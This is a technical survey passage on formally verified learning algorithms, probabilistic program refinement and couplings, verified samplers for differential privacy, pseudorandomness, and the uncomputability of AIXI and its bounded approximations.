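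Some formal regret proofs assume important steps without proving them. *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (Basu, 2026) uses the bandit algorithm OFUL to choose which materials to simulate. OFUL assumes that an option's expected reward is a linear function of its features. The paper's Lean formalization has 57 theorems and no unproved goals, but it relies on 12 axioms about matrices. Facts about matrices are usually provable, so these axioms can probably be replaced with proofs.

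Basu also compared the regret bound with 60 simulated runs, and none exceeded it. This is weak evidence that the program is correct, because choosing at random would probably have passed the test too. On the synthetic benchmark, OFUL's average total regret was 276, compared with 280 for random choice.

A formalization can also leave out part of a proof by making it a hypothesis of the theorem. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) does this openly for the statistical parts of its results. A hypothesis is better than an axiom because it appears in the theorem's statement, but anyone applying the theorem still has to prove it.

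Guarantees for agents built on language models can depend mostly on such hypotheses. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write lessons from past tasks into memory while the model's weights stay fixed. It defines regret by comparing the agent with complete alternative procedures that would have built up their own memories. All thirteen numbered results have Lean proofs. The main result is that average regret vanishes under a list of conditions. One condition is that, as long as the agent has not found a useful lesson, its next attempt finds one with probability at least $\rho$. The chance of having found none after $k$ attempts is then at most $(1-\rho)^k$, which is about 0.5% for $\rho=0.1$ and $k=50$.

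The condition must hold after every possible run of failures. A real model that kept repeating the same bad idea would violate it, and nobody knows how to prove a useful $\rho$ for a large language model. Li and colleagues state that applications must establish these conditions. They also construct an artificial agent that provably meets them. With 10,100 tasks, its regret is at most about 370, whereas never reflecting gives a regret of 10,100. This example shows that the conditions are consistent, but it compares the agent with only two alternatives.

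### Proofs about learning code that runs

A few projects have tried to connect a theorem about learning to a program that runs.

Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill built Certigrad in an early version of Lean in 2017. It computes gradients, which a training program uses to adjust a network's weights. When a model involves random sampling, the computed gradients are random too. The team proved that these gradients are correct on average, though not that training leads to a good model. They then used Certigrad to train an image model and got results comparable to TensorFlow's. The proof uses real numbers, but the program ran with floating-point numbers and an unverified library for matrix operations. The proof also assumes that the random numbers have the right distributions.

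Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart's MLCert, from 2019, connects a generalisation bound in Rocq to networks that people trained with TensorFlow to recognise handwritten characters. TensorFlow can remain unverified, because the bound holds for whichever network it picks from a finite class. Rounded weights also cause no difficulty, since the proof only needs to count the possible networks. The remaining assumption about chance is that the examples are independent draws from the distribution the network will face. To guarantee with 99% confidence that the true error rate is at most 5 percentage points above the measured one, a standard form of the bound requires

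$$n\ge\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|+\ln 100}{2\times 0.05^2}$$

examples, where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of possible networks. For 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, that is about 2.2 million training examples, and the number grows in proportion to the number of weights. But if someone tests one finished network on fresh data, $|\mathcal F|=1$ and 922 examples are enough, whatever its size. For large networks, testing on fresh data is clearly the more practical option.

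In 2021 Joseph Tassarotti and colleagues proved in Lean that a very simple learner works. A decision stump labels a number positive if it is below some threshold, and the learner sets its threshold at the largest positive example it has seen. Its error exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if all $n$ examples miss a region just below the true threshold, and the chance of that is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 5% error and 99% confidence, 90 examples are enough. Sonoda and colleagues report that the formal proof required technical details that textbooks skip, such as showing that the learner's output has a well-defined probability distribution. The function in the proof compares exact real numbers, so an executable version needs a different number type. Since the learner only compares numbers, rounding would enter only through the data.

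The closest result to a running agent with a regret bound is a 2018 Rocq implementation of multiplicative weights by Samuel Merten, Bagnall and Stewart. The algorithm keeps a weight for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by $1-\eta c$, where $c$ is that action's cost. With costs between $-1$ and $1$ and a suitable $\eta$, average regret after $T$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal A|/T}$. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.02.

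The team proved the regret bound for a mathematical version of the algorithm and then refined that version to an executable program, which Rocq converted to OCaml. This work connects links 1 and 2 of the chain. The program stores its weights as exact fractions, which avoids the rounding problem in link 4 but makes the arithmetic slower. The proof doesn't cover the OCaml compiler or the routine that draws random actions. The team used the algorithm to build routers and load balancers with proven performance guarantees.

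| Work | What it proves | Main assumptions | Connection to running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vajjha and colleagues | Value and policy iteration reach an optimal policy | Known, finite MDP; exact reals | None |
| Schäffeler and Abdulaziz | Planning algorithms are correct | Known MDP | Executable verified solvers |
| Zhang | Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning converge | Finite MDP, fixed policy, specific step sizes | None; exact reals |
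| Sonoda and colleagues | Training averages are close to true averages | Independent examples, bounded functions | None |
| Degenne and Rauber | Regret bounds for two bandit algorithms | Random rewards; exact reals | Floating-point translation planned |
| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | Regret bound for choosing $m$ of $d$ items | Bounded losses; adversary cannot see the current draw | None; exact reals |
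| Basu | Results about a linear bandit algorithm | Linear rewards; 12 matrix axioms | Separate screening program |
| Li and colleagues | Average regret of a reflective agent vanishes | Success rate and other conditions left to the user | None for real language models |
| Certigrad | Sampled gradients are correct on average | Exact reals, correct random draws | Trained a model with floating-point numbers |
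| MLCert | Error on new data is close to measured error | Independent examples, finite class of networks | Applied to networks trained in TensorFlow |
| Decision stumps | A threshold learner needs few examples | Independent, correctly labelled examples | Needs a version without exact reals |
| Multiplicative weights | Average regret shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ | Bounded costs, correct random draws | Executable, with exact fractions |

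## How is refinement proved for agents that act at random?

The regret bound for multiplicative weights assumes that a routine draws each action with exactly the stated probability. Link 3 of the chain is the proof that a real routine does this. Ordinary refinement cannot prove it, because it treats a coin toss as a free choice. That is why the corridor agent could always step left and still meet its specification.

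### Choosing before or after the coin lands

Write $S\oplus_p T$ for a program that runs $S$ with probability $p$ and $T$ otherwise. In the two programs below, a fair coin sets $x$ and the implementer chooses $y$:

$$\begin{aligned}\textit{Early}:&\quad (y:=0\,\sqcap\, y:=1)\,;\;(x:=0\,\oplus_{1/2}\, x:=1)\\ \textit{Late}:&\quad (x:=0\,\oplus_{1/2}\, x:=1)\,;\;(y:=0\,\sqcap\, y:=1)\end{aligned}$$

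In *Early*, $x$ equals $y$ with probability 1/2, whatever the implementer does. In *Late*, the implementer can look at the coin first and make $y$ always match it or never match it. The two programs have the same ordinary weakest preconditions, since either one can end in any of the four possible states.

In the 1990s Annabelle McIver, Carroll Morgan and colleagues, building on work by Dexter Kozen, solved this problem by replacing conditions with numbers. Instead of a condition $R$, they use a function $f$ that gives every final state a non-negative number, such as a reward. Then $wp(S,f)$ is the expected value of $f$ that $S$ guarantees, however the implementer settles the free choices. Runs that never end count as 0. The rules for assignments and sequences stay the same, and the other two are

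$$\begin{aligned} wp(S\sqcap T,\,f)&=\min\big(wp(S,f),\,wp(T,f)\big)\\ wp(S\oplus_p T,\,f)&=p\cdot wp(S,f)+(1-p)\cdot wp(T,f)\end{aligned}$$

$wp$ is called an expectation transformer because it now turns one expected value into another. Let $f$ be 1 if $x=y$ and 0 otherwise. For *Early*, the average over the coin flip is 1/2 for either value of $y$, so the minimum is 1/2. For *Late*, the minimum over $y$ is 0 for either value of $x$, so the average is 0.

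The new definition of refinement is

$$S\sqsubseteq T\quad\text{if and only if}\quad wp(S,f)\le wp(T,f)\ \text{ for every non-negative } f$$

*Late* does not refine *Early*, because it guarantees 0 where *Early* guarantees 1/2. But *Early* refines *Late*, since an implementer who may look at the coin can ignore it. A developer may therefore move a free choice from after a toss to before it, but not from before to after. Refinement now preserves any lower bound on expected reward, as the corridor agent's theorem required. Since endless runs count as 0, a program could lower its expected cost by never finishing, so a theorem about costs must be restated in terms of rewards.

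The order of tosses and choices also matters in concurrent programs, where a scheduler decides which thread runs next. *A Separation Logic for Concurrent Randomized Programs* (Tassarotti and Harper, 2018) describes a counter that stores a number $k$ to represent a count of $2^k-1$. To record an event, a thread draws 64 random bits, reads $k$, and raises $k$ by 1 only if the first $k$ bits are all 0. Suppose $k=1$, one thread's bits begin 01, and another's begin 00. If the 00 thread goes first, only that thread raises $k$, and the counter reads 3, which is correct. If the 01 thread goes first, both raise $k$, and the counter reads 7. A scheduler that favours the second kind of order can therefore inflate the count.

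Tassarotti and Harper designed a counter that reads a count $k$, then adds $k+1$ with probability $1/(k+1)$, with a lower limit on that probability. Each event adds 1 on average, whatever the other threads do in the meantime. They proved in Rocq that this counter is correct on average under every scheduler.

### Couplings

Calculating expected values through a long program is laborious, so it is often easier to compare the program with a simpler one using a coupling. A coupling of two distributions is a distribution over pairs in which the first members follow one distribution and the second members follow the other. For example, *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (Hsu, 2017) couples two fair coins so that they always land on opposite sides. The pairs (heads, tails) and (tails, heads) each have probability 1/2, so each coin on its own is still fair.

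Suppose two versions of the running example break the tie between actions 1 and 2 with a coin. One takes action 1 on heads, and the other on tails. Under the opposite-sides coupling, both versions take the same action in every pair of runs, so they take action 1 with the same probability. The real programs toss separate coins, but the proof can pair the coins in whatever way is convenient because the probability that a program takes action 1 depends only on its own coin.

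In 2009 Gilles Barthe, Benjamin Grégoire and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin published pRHL, a logic for cryptographic proofs about pairs of programs. Hsu and his collaborators later recognised that pRHL proofs construct couplings. In a pRHL proof, the prover steps through both programs together. When both draw from $\{0,\dots,N\}$, the prover picks a one-to-one matching $g$ and continues as if one program drew $n$ and the other drew $g(n)$. The rest of the proof is about a pair of ordinary runs and needs no probabilities.

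When the programs also make free choices, the proof must show that for every way of settling the concrete program's choices, there is a way of settling the abstract program's choices so that a coupling exists. Polaris, the logic that Tassarotti and Harper built for their counter, extends couplings to this case.

### Coins tossed at different times

The pRHL rule applies only when both programs are about to make their draws. *Asynchronous Probabilistic Couplings in Higher-Order Separation Logic* (Gregersen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which this never happens. Adapted to the agent, an eager version tosses a coin at start-up and stores the result for the first tie, while a lazy version tosses the coin when the first tie occurs and then stores the result. The two behave the same in any surrounding program, but the eager version finishes its toss before the lazy version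 begins. Some pRHL tools can swap statements to line up the draws, but in languages where programs pass functions around and share memory, justifying a swap can be as hard as the original problem.

Gregersen and colleagues' logic, Clutch, gives the lazy agent a tape, a list of future results that exists only in the proof. When the eager agent tosses its coin, the proof writes the same result on the lazy agent's tape, and the lazy agent reads it when the tie arrives. They call this pairing of a coin toss with a tape write an asynchronous coupling. The proof maintains the invariant that either the result is on the tape and the lazy agent has stored nothing, or the lazy agent has stored that result. The proof erases the tapes at the end, so the theorem is about the original programs.

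Clutch proves contextual refinement. A program $e_1$ refines $e_2$ in this sense if, for every well-typed surrounding program $C$,

$$\Pr(C[e_1]\text{ finishes})\le\Pr(C[e_2]\text{ finishes})$$

Looking only at whether programs finish loses no information, because $C$ can be chosen to loop forever unless the agent takes action 1. But the inequality allows the refined program to finish less often, which McIver and Morgan's definition forbids. Under the inequality, an endless loop contextually refines every program. The useful theorems therefore prove equivalence, which is refinement in both directions.

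### An action with probability one third

Suppose all three actions are tied, and the agent must take each with probability 1/3 using fair bits. No program that uses at most a fixed number of bits can do this exactly, because $k$ bits have $2^k$ equally likely patterns and 3 does not divide $2^k$.

The usual solution is rejection sampling. The agent draws two bits, takes action 0, 1 or 2 on 00, 01 or 10, and tries again on 11. On each try, it takes action 0 with probability 1/4 and starts over with probability 1/4, so the probability $p$ that it eventually takes action 0 satisfies $p=\tfrac14+\tfrac14p$, which gives $p=\tfrac13$. The agent needs 4/3 tries on average, but there is no limit on how many it might need.

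An agent that must respond in time could stop after 20 tries and take action 0. All 20 fail with probability $(1/4)^{20}=2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. This program doesn't refine the ideal draw, because it takes actions 1 and 2 slightly too rarely. It does satisfy a weaker definition, approximate refinement:

$$S\sqsubseteq_\varepsilon T\quad\text{if and only if}\quad wp(S,f)\le wp(T,f)+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } f \text{ with values in } [0,1]$$

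Here $S$ is the ideal draw, $T$ is the program that stops, and $\varepsilon=2^{-40}$. The possible loss scales with the limit on $f$, so if rewards could reach 1,000, the loss could reach $1000\,\varepsilon$. Haselwarter, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Relational Reasoning for Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs*, define approximate couplings with the same kind of inequality between expected values. If such a coupling exists in each direction and matches equal results, the probability of any event differs between the two programs by at most $\varepsilon$.

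Errors add when programs run one after another. If $S\sqsubseteq_\varepsilon S'$ and $T\sqsubseteq_\delta T'$, then

$$\begin{aligned} wp(S;T,\,f)&=wp(S,\,wp(T,f))\\&\le wp(S,\,wp(T',f))+\delta\\&\le wp(S',\,wp(T',f))+\varepsilon+\delta\end{aligned}$$

This holds even if later decisions depend on earlier ones. Over a billion decisions, the total error is at most $10^9\times2^{-40}$, or about 0.0009.

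A total error below 0.001 may still be too large to preserve a regret bound, because in the worst case one wrong action could make the agent lose all its later rewards. If each decision earns between 0 and 1, the error bound allows an expected loss of about 900,000 over a billion decisions. A regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of decisions might be around 32,000. A limit of 40 tries reduces the possible loss to less than a millionth of one reward, and the average number of tries is still about 4/3.

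### Spending a budget of errors

Adding up worst cases can overstate the error. *Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) presents Eris, a logic that treats the allowed probability of error as a resource, measured in credits, that a proof can split and use up. A proof that starts with $\varepsilon$ credits shows that the program crashes or returns a wrong result with probability at most $\varepsilon$. At each random draw, the proof may assign different amounts of credit to different outcomes, provided that the average does not exceed the credit available before the draw.

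Suppose the number of decisions in an episode is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 100, and each decision can fail with probability $\varepsilon$. A worst-case bound on the probability of any failure would be $100\,\varepsilon$. In Eris, the proof assigns $n\varepsilon$ credits to the case with $n$ decisions, for an average of only $50\,\varepsilon$.

The same accounting proves that rejection sampling finishes with probability 1. Suppose the proof starts with $2^{-40}$ credits. An accepted try needs none, so all the credit can go to rejection, which has probability 1/4, and this multiplies the credit by 4. After 20 rejections there is $4^{20}\times2^{-40}=1$ credit, which is enough to close the case because a probability of failure is never more than 1. The argument works for any positive starting amount, so the probability of running forever is smaller than every positive number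 and must be 0.

Haselwarter and colleagues extended error credits to pairs of programs in a logic called Approxis, and used it to prove that a rejection sampler and an ideal draw are exactly equivalent. They know of no earlier logic that could prove this with couplings. The proof is difficult because the sampler may draw many times while the ideal program draws only once. Approxis has a rule that matches the ideal draw with the sampler's accepted attempt and keeps the ideal draw pending after each rejection.

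*Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to programs with several threads, using a logic called Foxtrot. Foxtrot does not allow the results of future tosses to be written on the abstract program's tapes, because a scheduler could then base its choices on those results before the tosses happen, which would turn *Early* into *Late*.

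One of its examples is `randombytes_uniform`, a function in the cryptographic library Sodium that returns a random whole number below $n$. The function draws 32-bit numbers until one is at least $2^{32}\bmod n$, then returns the remainder after dividing that number by $n$. For $n=3$ it rejects only the number 0, and each remainder comes from exactly 1,431,655,765 of the other numbers. The proof is about a version of the function written in an ML-like language and models reading from the system's random device as an ideal draw.

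Foxtrot compares the highest probabilities that any scheduler can achieve. For a uniform choice among three actions, this means no scheduler can raise any action's probability above 1/3. If the program also finishes with probability 1, all three probabilities must be exactly 1/3. The logic doesn't prove that a concurrent program finishes under every scheduler. The Foxtrot paper leaves that proof to future work.

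The newest logic in this family, presented in *Elton* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), handles agents that face an opponent. Suppose an agent secretly draws one of three actions, and unknown code then guesses which. If the code cannot see the draw, it guesses correctly with probability at most 1/3. This is hard to prove in Eris alone, because the proof must choose at the draw which outcome to assign its credit to, before the guess is made. Liu's completeness proof for Eris does not help, because it covers only programs without unknown code. *Elton* solves the problem by leaving the draw unresolved in the proof, as a set of equally likely values, until the guess has arrived.

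Elton can also prove that an opponent cannot bias a hidden fair bit by re-tossing or flipping it without reading it. An opponent who could read the bit could force it to either value. Regret theorems for adversarial settings often depend on the same condition. For instance, the bound by Bacchiocchi and colleagues assumes that the adversary cannot see the agent's current draw.

### Verified samplers in use

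Amazon Web Services uses verified samplers for differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics with enough random noise to hide any one person's data. A randomised query $M$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $t$ and $t'$ that differ by one record and any set $A$ of outputs,

$$\Pr(M(t)\in A)\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr(M(t')\in A)$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, one person's record can raise the probability of an output by at most about 11%. To publish a count, a program can add a whole number $z$ drawn from the discrete Laplace distribution:

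$$\Pr(z)=\frac{e^{1/t}-1}{e^{1/t}+1}\,e^{-|z|/t}$$

Here $t$ is the scale parameter of the noise. One record changes the count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most $e^{1/t}$. Setting $t=10$ therefore gives $\epsilon=0.1$. The guarantee depends on drawing the noise correctly, and attackers have exploited samplers that used floating-point numbers.

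SampCert, described in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024), uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. More than 12,000 lines of Lean proof establish the exact output distributions of its discrete Laplace and Gaussian samplers. The proofs handle loops by first stopping them after $k$ rounds. The agent's sampler, stopped after $k$ tries, returns each action with probability $(1-4^{-k})/3$, which approaches 1/3 as $k$ grows. The missing probability belongs to runs that have not finished, and the proofs do not have to rescale the probabilities of the finished runs at each stage.

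De Medeiros and colleagues also proved that two Laplace samplers, one faster for small scales and the other for large scales, have the same distribution. Late in the project, they made the program switch between them as it runs, and the privacy proofs needed only superficial changes. The resulting Gaussian sampler is more than twice as fast as one of the two existing implementations they tested. The other implementation is faster than theirs for small amounts of noise, but it uses some floating-point arithmetic.

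Amazon has deployed the samplers but not SampCert's verified queries. The deployed code is translated from Lean to the language Dafny and then to Python, so its trusted base includes those translations. A separate route through Lean's own compiler adds 57 lines of trusted C++, which read random bytes from the operating system. The Lean proofs assume that the random bytes are independent and that all 256 values are equally likely for each byte. The proofs do not cover running time. One of the Laplace samplers repeats a trial until it fails and uses the number of trials as the size of the noise, so an attacker who can time it may learn something about the noise.

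### Where the random bits come from

Operating systems gather a short seed from unpredictable physical events and stretch it with a pseudorandom generator, so the bits they supply are not ideally random. A generator with a 256-bit seed has at most $2^{256}$ possible output streams, a tiny fraction of all streams a million bits long. A test that tried every seed could tell its output from ideal random bits almost every time. For long streams, $\varepsilon$ would therefore have to be close to 1, and approximate refinement as defined above fails.

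Cryptographers ask for less. They require that no efficient test $D$ can tell the generator's output $G(s)$, for a random seed $s$, from a truly random stream $u$:

$$\big|\Pr(D(G(s))=1)-\Pr(D(u)=1)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

Nobody has proved this for a generator in practical use. An unconditional proof would imply that P ≠ NP. People trust the standard generators because years of attempts to break them have failed.

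Some steps of the argument have been proved. For example, a generator that encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with a 128-bit block cipher never repeats a block, whereas truly random blocks occasionally would. Haselwarter and colleagues verified a classic lemma that limits how much this difference helps a test tell the two apart. Several published proofs of the lemma contained mistakes. With $Q$ blocks and $N$ possible values, the difference in any test's success is at most $Q(Q-1)/2N$, which is about $2^{-65}$ for $2^{32}$ blocks. It remains a conjecture that no efficient test can distinguish the cipher itself from a random permutation. *On Separation Logic, Computational Independence, and Pseudorandomness (Extended Version)* (2024) offers a logic for such arguments, with formulas that stay true when one distribution is replaced by another that efficient tests can't distinguish from it.

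If the conjecture holds, an agent can safely use the generator in most settings. Suppose the agent's total reward lies between 0 and 1. If switching from true random bits to generated ones changed the expected reward by more than $\varepsilon$, running the agent in its environment would be a test that breaks the generator. This argument requires the agent and its environment to be efficient. With generated bits, a regret theorem proved for every possible adversary holds only against those with limited computing power. An adversary without that limit could try all the seeds, find the one that fits the agent's past actions, and predict the next action.

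Many programs use generators that do not meet even this standard. Python's `random` module uses the Mersenne Twister, and anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can calculate all the later ones. Poor seeds are just as dangerous. From 2006 to 2008, Debian's version of the cryptographic library OpenSSL seeded its generator with little more than a process number, which had about 32,768 possible values. SampCert's proofs would still have checked on such a machine, because they assume that the bytes are random.

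## Can a program refine an ideal agent that cannot be computed?

A sampler that stops after 20 tries has a known error relative to the ideal draw, and raising the limit can make this error as small as we want. The error in link 2 of the chain, from an ideal agent to a computable algorithm, cannot always be made arbitrarily small. No program can run AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, and for some versions of AIXI, no program can even stay within a certain distance of it.

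### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

AIXI builds on a method for predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Take a universal computer $U$, which can run any program, and feed it fair coin tosses as its program. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,x\sqsubseteq U(p)}2^{-|p|}$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, leaving out extensions of programs already counted. The length of $p$ in bits is $|p|$. A 10-bit program adds about 0.001 and a 20-bit program about 0.000001, so short programs get the most weight. After seeing $x$, the method predicts symbol $a$ with probability $M(xa)/M(x)$. If the data come from a computable distribution, and someone who knew it would make $E$ errors, this method makes at most $E+O(\sqrt E)$ errors.

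Marcus Hutter turned the predictor into an agent in 2000. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, define it with a class $\mathcal M$ of environments. For each environment $\nu$ in the class, $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability of the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. A percept consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The class contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. AIXI's beliefs are a weighted mixture of all of them:

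$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The weights $w_\nu$ are positive, add up to at most 1, and are larger for simpler environments. After a history $h$, the value of taking action $a_t$ is

$$V^*_\xi(ha_t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=t}^{m}\gamma_i r_i\Big)\,\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h\,\|\,a_{t:m})$$

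Here $\gamma_i$ is the weight of the reward at step $i$, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of these weights from step $t$ onwards. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps values between 0 and 1. The last factor is the probability of the future percepts given the history and the actions. The formula averages over what the environment might do and maximises over what the agent could do next, one step at a time. AIXI takes an action with the highest value, so it is the agent of the running example with exact values in place of the estimates $\hat q$.

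According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Other agents may do better in particular environments.

### How uncomputable it is

To approximate $M(x)$, a program can run all possible programs in parallel and add $2^{-|p|}$ for each program $p$ that prints $x$. The total approaches $M(x)$ from below, but nobody can calculate the remaining gap, because a program that has not yet printed $x$ may still do so.

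A function $f$ is limit computable if some program $\varphi$ produces a sequence of answers that converges to the right one:

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\varphi(x,k)=f(x)$$

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise a computer cannot approach it at all. But limit computability does not give an implementer a way to know when to stop computing. Let $\varphi(n,k)$ be 0 if the $n$th program is still running after $k$ steps and 1 if it has stopped. For each $n$ the answer changes at most once, but a program that could calculate when the answer is final would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) includes a Lean proof about an approximation of this kind, which changes at most once and has no computable bound on when it settles. An agent has to act at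 some point, so its developer must choose a $k$ without knowing whether it is large enough.

For some choices of the universal computer $U$, AIXI as defined above is not even limit computable. Leike and Hutter trace this to two difficulties, one of which is ties between actions. If three actions have true values 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, the approximations to the last two may keep overtaking each other forever, so a program that reports the action with the highest current estimate may never settle on one. Accepting any action within a small margin of the best removes this problem.

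The other difficulty is that some programs print part of a sequence and then run forever without printing more. These programs make some environments in the mixture end early, and no algorithm can filter them out, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The formula above counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Suppose action 0 gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while action 1 gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues without further rewards. By the formula, action 0 has value 0, so the agent takes action 1. Leike and Hutter therefore use a definition that counts each reward when it arrives. Under that definition, a policy whose value is always within $\varepsilon$ of the best is limit computable.

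### Why exact refinement fails

As a specification, AIXI requires a program to return, after every history $h$, an action $a$ with $V^*_\xi(ha)\ge V^*_\xi(hb)$ for every action $b$. The program may break ties arbitrarily. Leike and Hutter prove that no program meets this specification, regardless of which universal computer defines the prior.

Suppose a program $\pi$ always chose a best action. Someone could write an environment that runs $\pi$ alongside the agent, gives reward 0 while the agent does what $\pi$ would do, and gives reward 1 at every step after the agent first does something else. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in the mixture $\xi$. An agent that follows $\pi$ there receives only zero rewards. The mixture comes to predict more zeros, so the value of continuing with $\pi$ falls towards 0, eventually below $w$. But departing from $\pi$ is worth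 at least $w$, because this environment fits everything seen so far and would give reward 1 at every step from then on. So $\pi$ eventually fails to choose a best action, which contradicts the assumption.

Random bits do not help. If a program using them always ended with a permitted action, a deterministic program could search for a sequence of bits on which the first program finishes and return the same action.

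AIXI's specification passes Morgan and colleagues' feasibility test because it always permits at least one action, since one of finitely many actions must have the highest value. It is therefore not a "miracle", the refinement calculus's term for an infeasible specification. Under the law for assignments, "set $a$ to an action that maximises $V^*_\xi$" is even a valid refinement. A developer could take many valid steps before noticing that none of them will lead to code, although in Lean the `noncomputable` marker would at least give a warning.

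Proving that a suitable program exists would not be enough either. If AIXI acts for only 1,000 steps, there are finitely many histories, and a table listing a best action for each one is a program. So some program refines the 1,000-step version, and the proof takes a few lines of ordinary logic. But no algorithm can produce a correct table for every number of steps.

### Specifying the result instead of the agent

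A developer can drop AIXI from the specification and require only a regret bound over a stated class of environments. The ideal agent then appears only in the proof. For example, the regret bound for the verified multiplicative-weights program compares it with the best fixed action in hindsight, which the program does not need in advance.

No deterministic program can have low regret in all computable environments, so the class of environments must be limited. For every such program, there is a computable trap environment that gives the program no reward, but gives a policy that departs from it once a reward of 1 at every later step.

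Even a perfect implementation of AIXI might perform poorly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" prior, due to Leike and Hutter, that gives high weight to environments that punish the agent forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. With this prior, if the policy earns a reasonable reward in the real environment, AIXI follows it forever, even when much better policies exist. A developer who wants good performance in particular environments should include that in the specification, since implementing AIXI does not guarantee it.

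Whether a program can meet such a specification depends heavily on the comparison class. Vanessa Kosoy has looked for fast predictors that make few mistakes on sequences with a simple structure. One of her measures of this simplicity, ARC, is the size of the smallest description that generates a sequence by copying symbols from one evenly spaced set of positions to a later one. Her predictor runs in polynomial time and makes at most a constant times $\mathrm{ARC}(x)\log n$ mistakes on a sequence $x$ of length $n$. Another measure, ZLC, is based on interleaving shorter pieces, for example combining *abc*, *AB* and *1234* into *aA1bB2c*. Kosoy asked how much larger ARC can be than ZLC, because a small enough gap would give the same predictor a strong guarantee for both measures.

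Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, found the answer:

$$\mathrm{ARC}(x)\le 2n^{1/4}\,\mathrm{ZLC}(x)$$

No smaller power of $n$ is enough. For a million symbols the factor is about 63, and it keeps growing with $n$, so the existing predictor does not meet the guarantee Kosoy hoped for. It is an open question whether another fast predictor could meet it. AI agents found the constructions and proofs, and Lean has checked the paper's own results.

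### Refining an agent with limited resources

Hutter's own answer to uncomputability was a bounded agent called AIXItl. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes it, and an earlier paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, outlines the construction. The user sets a maximum program length $l$, a maximum running time $t$ per step and a maximum proof length. AIXItl considers programs that output an action and an estimate of the reward they will earn. At the start, it generates every bit string of the chosen proof length, keeps the programs that these strings prove never overestimate their own value, and discards any longer than $l$. At every step, it runs each remaining program for at most time $t$ and takes the action with the highest estimate.

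Each step takes time of order $t\cdot 2^l$. With programs of up to 100 bits and a millisecond for each, one step would take about $4\times10^{19}$ years. Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good, by a measure based on provable estimates, as any other agent within the same limits. This comparison leaves out any policy, however good, that has no short proof about its value. AIXItl also depends completely on its proof system. A flaw like the one in Lean's kernel would let a worthless program use a false proof to justify the highest possible estimate of its value, and AIXItl would then take that program's actions.

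AIXItl is a finite algorithm, so ordinary refinement applies to it, but nobody could run the result. Joel Veness and colleagues built a practical agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, by shrinking the class of environments. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), the agent encodes its experience in bits and predicts with prediction suffix trees, models in which the last few bits, up to a depth $D$, determine the probability of the next one. Like AIXI, it averages over all the models in its class and gives simpler ones more weight.

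For $D=5$ there are 458,330 such trees, but the agent needs to store only one tree with at most 63 nodes. Each node $n$ that is not a leaf holds the number

$$P_w^{n}=\tfrac12\,P_{kt}^{n}+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

where $P_{kt}^{n}$ is the probability that a simple counting rule gives to the bits seen in that context, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the node's two children. A lemma in the paper shows that the number at the root is exactly the weighted average over all the trees. In refinement terms, the lemma relates an abstract state, the mixture of 458,330 models, to a small concrete one, which is what a data refinement needs. So this part of the agent could have an exact proof.

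MC-AIXI-CTW's planning could not refine AIXI's, because it samples possible futures instead of searching all of them. MC-AIXI-CTW is also less general than AIXI. If a reward depends on something the agent saw more than $D$ bits ago, the right model may not be in the class of models it considers.

### Allowing a measured distance

Approximate refinement worked for samplers, so one could look for a program that is provably close to AIXI. The hard part is finding a distance that programs can achieve and that also preserves the guarantee.

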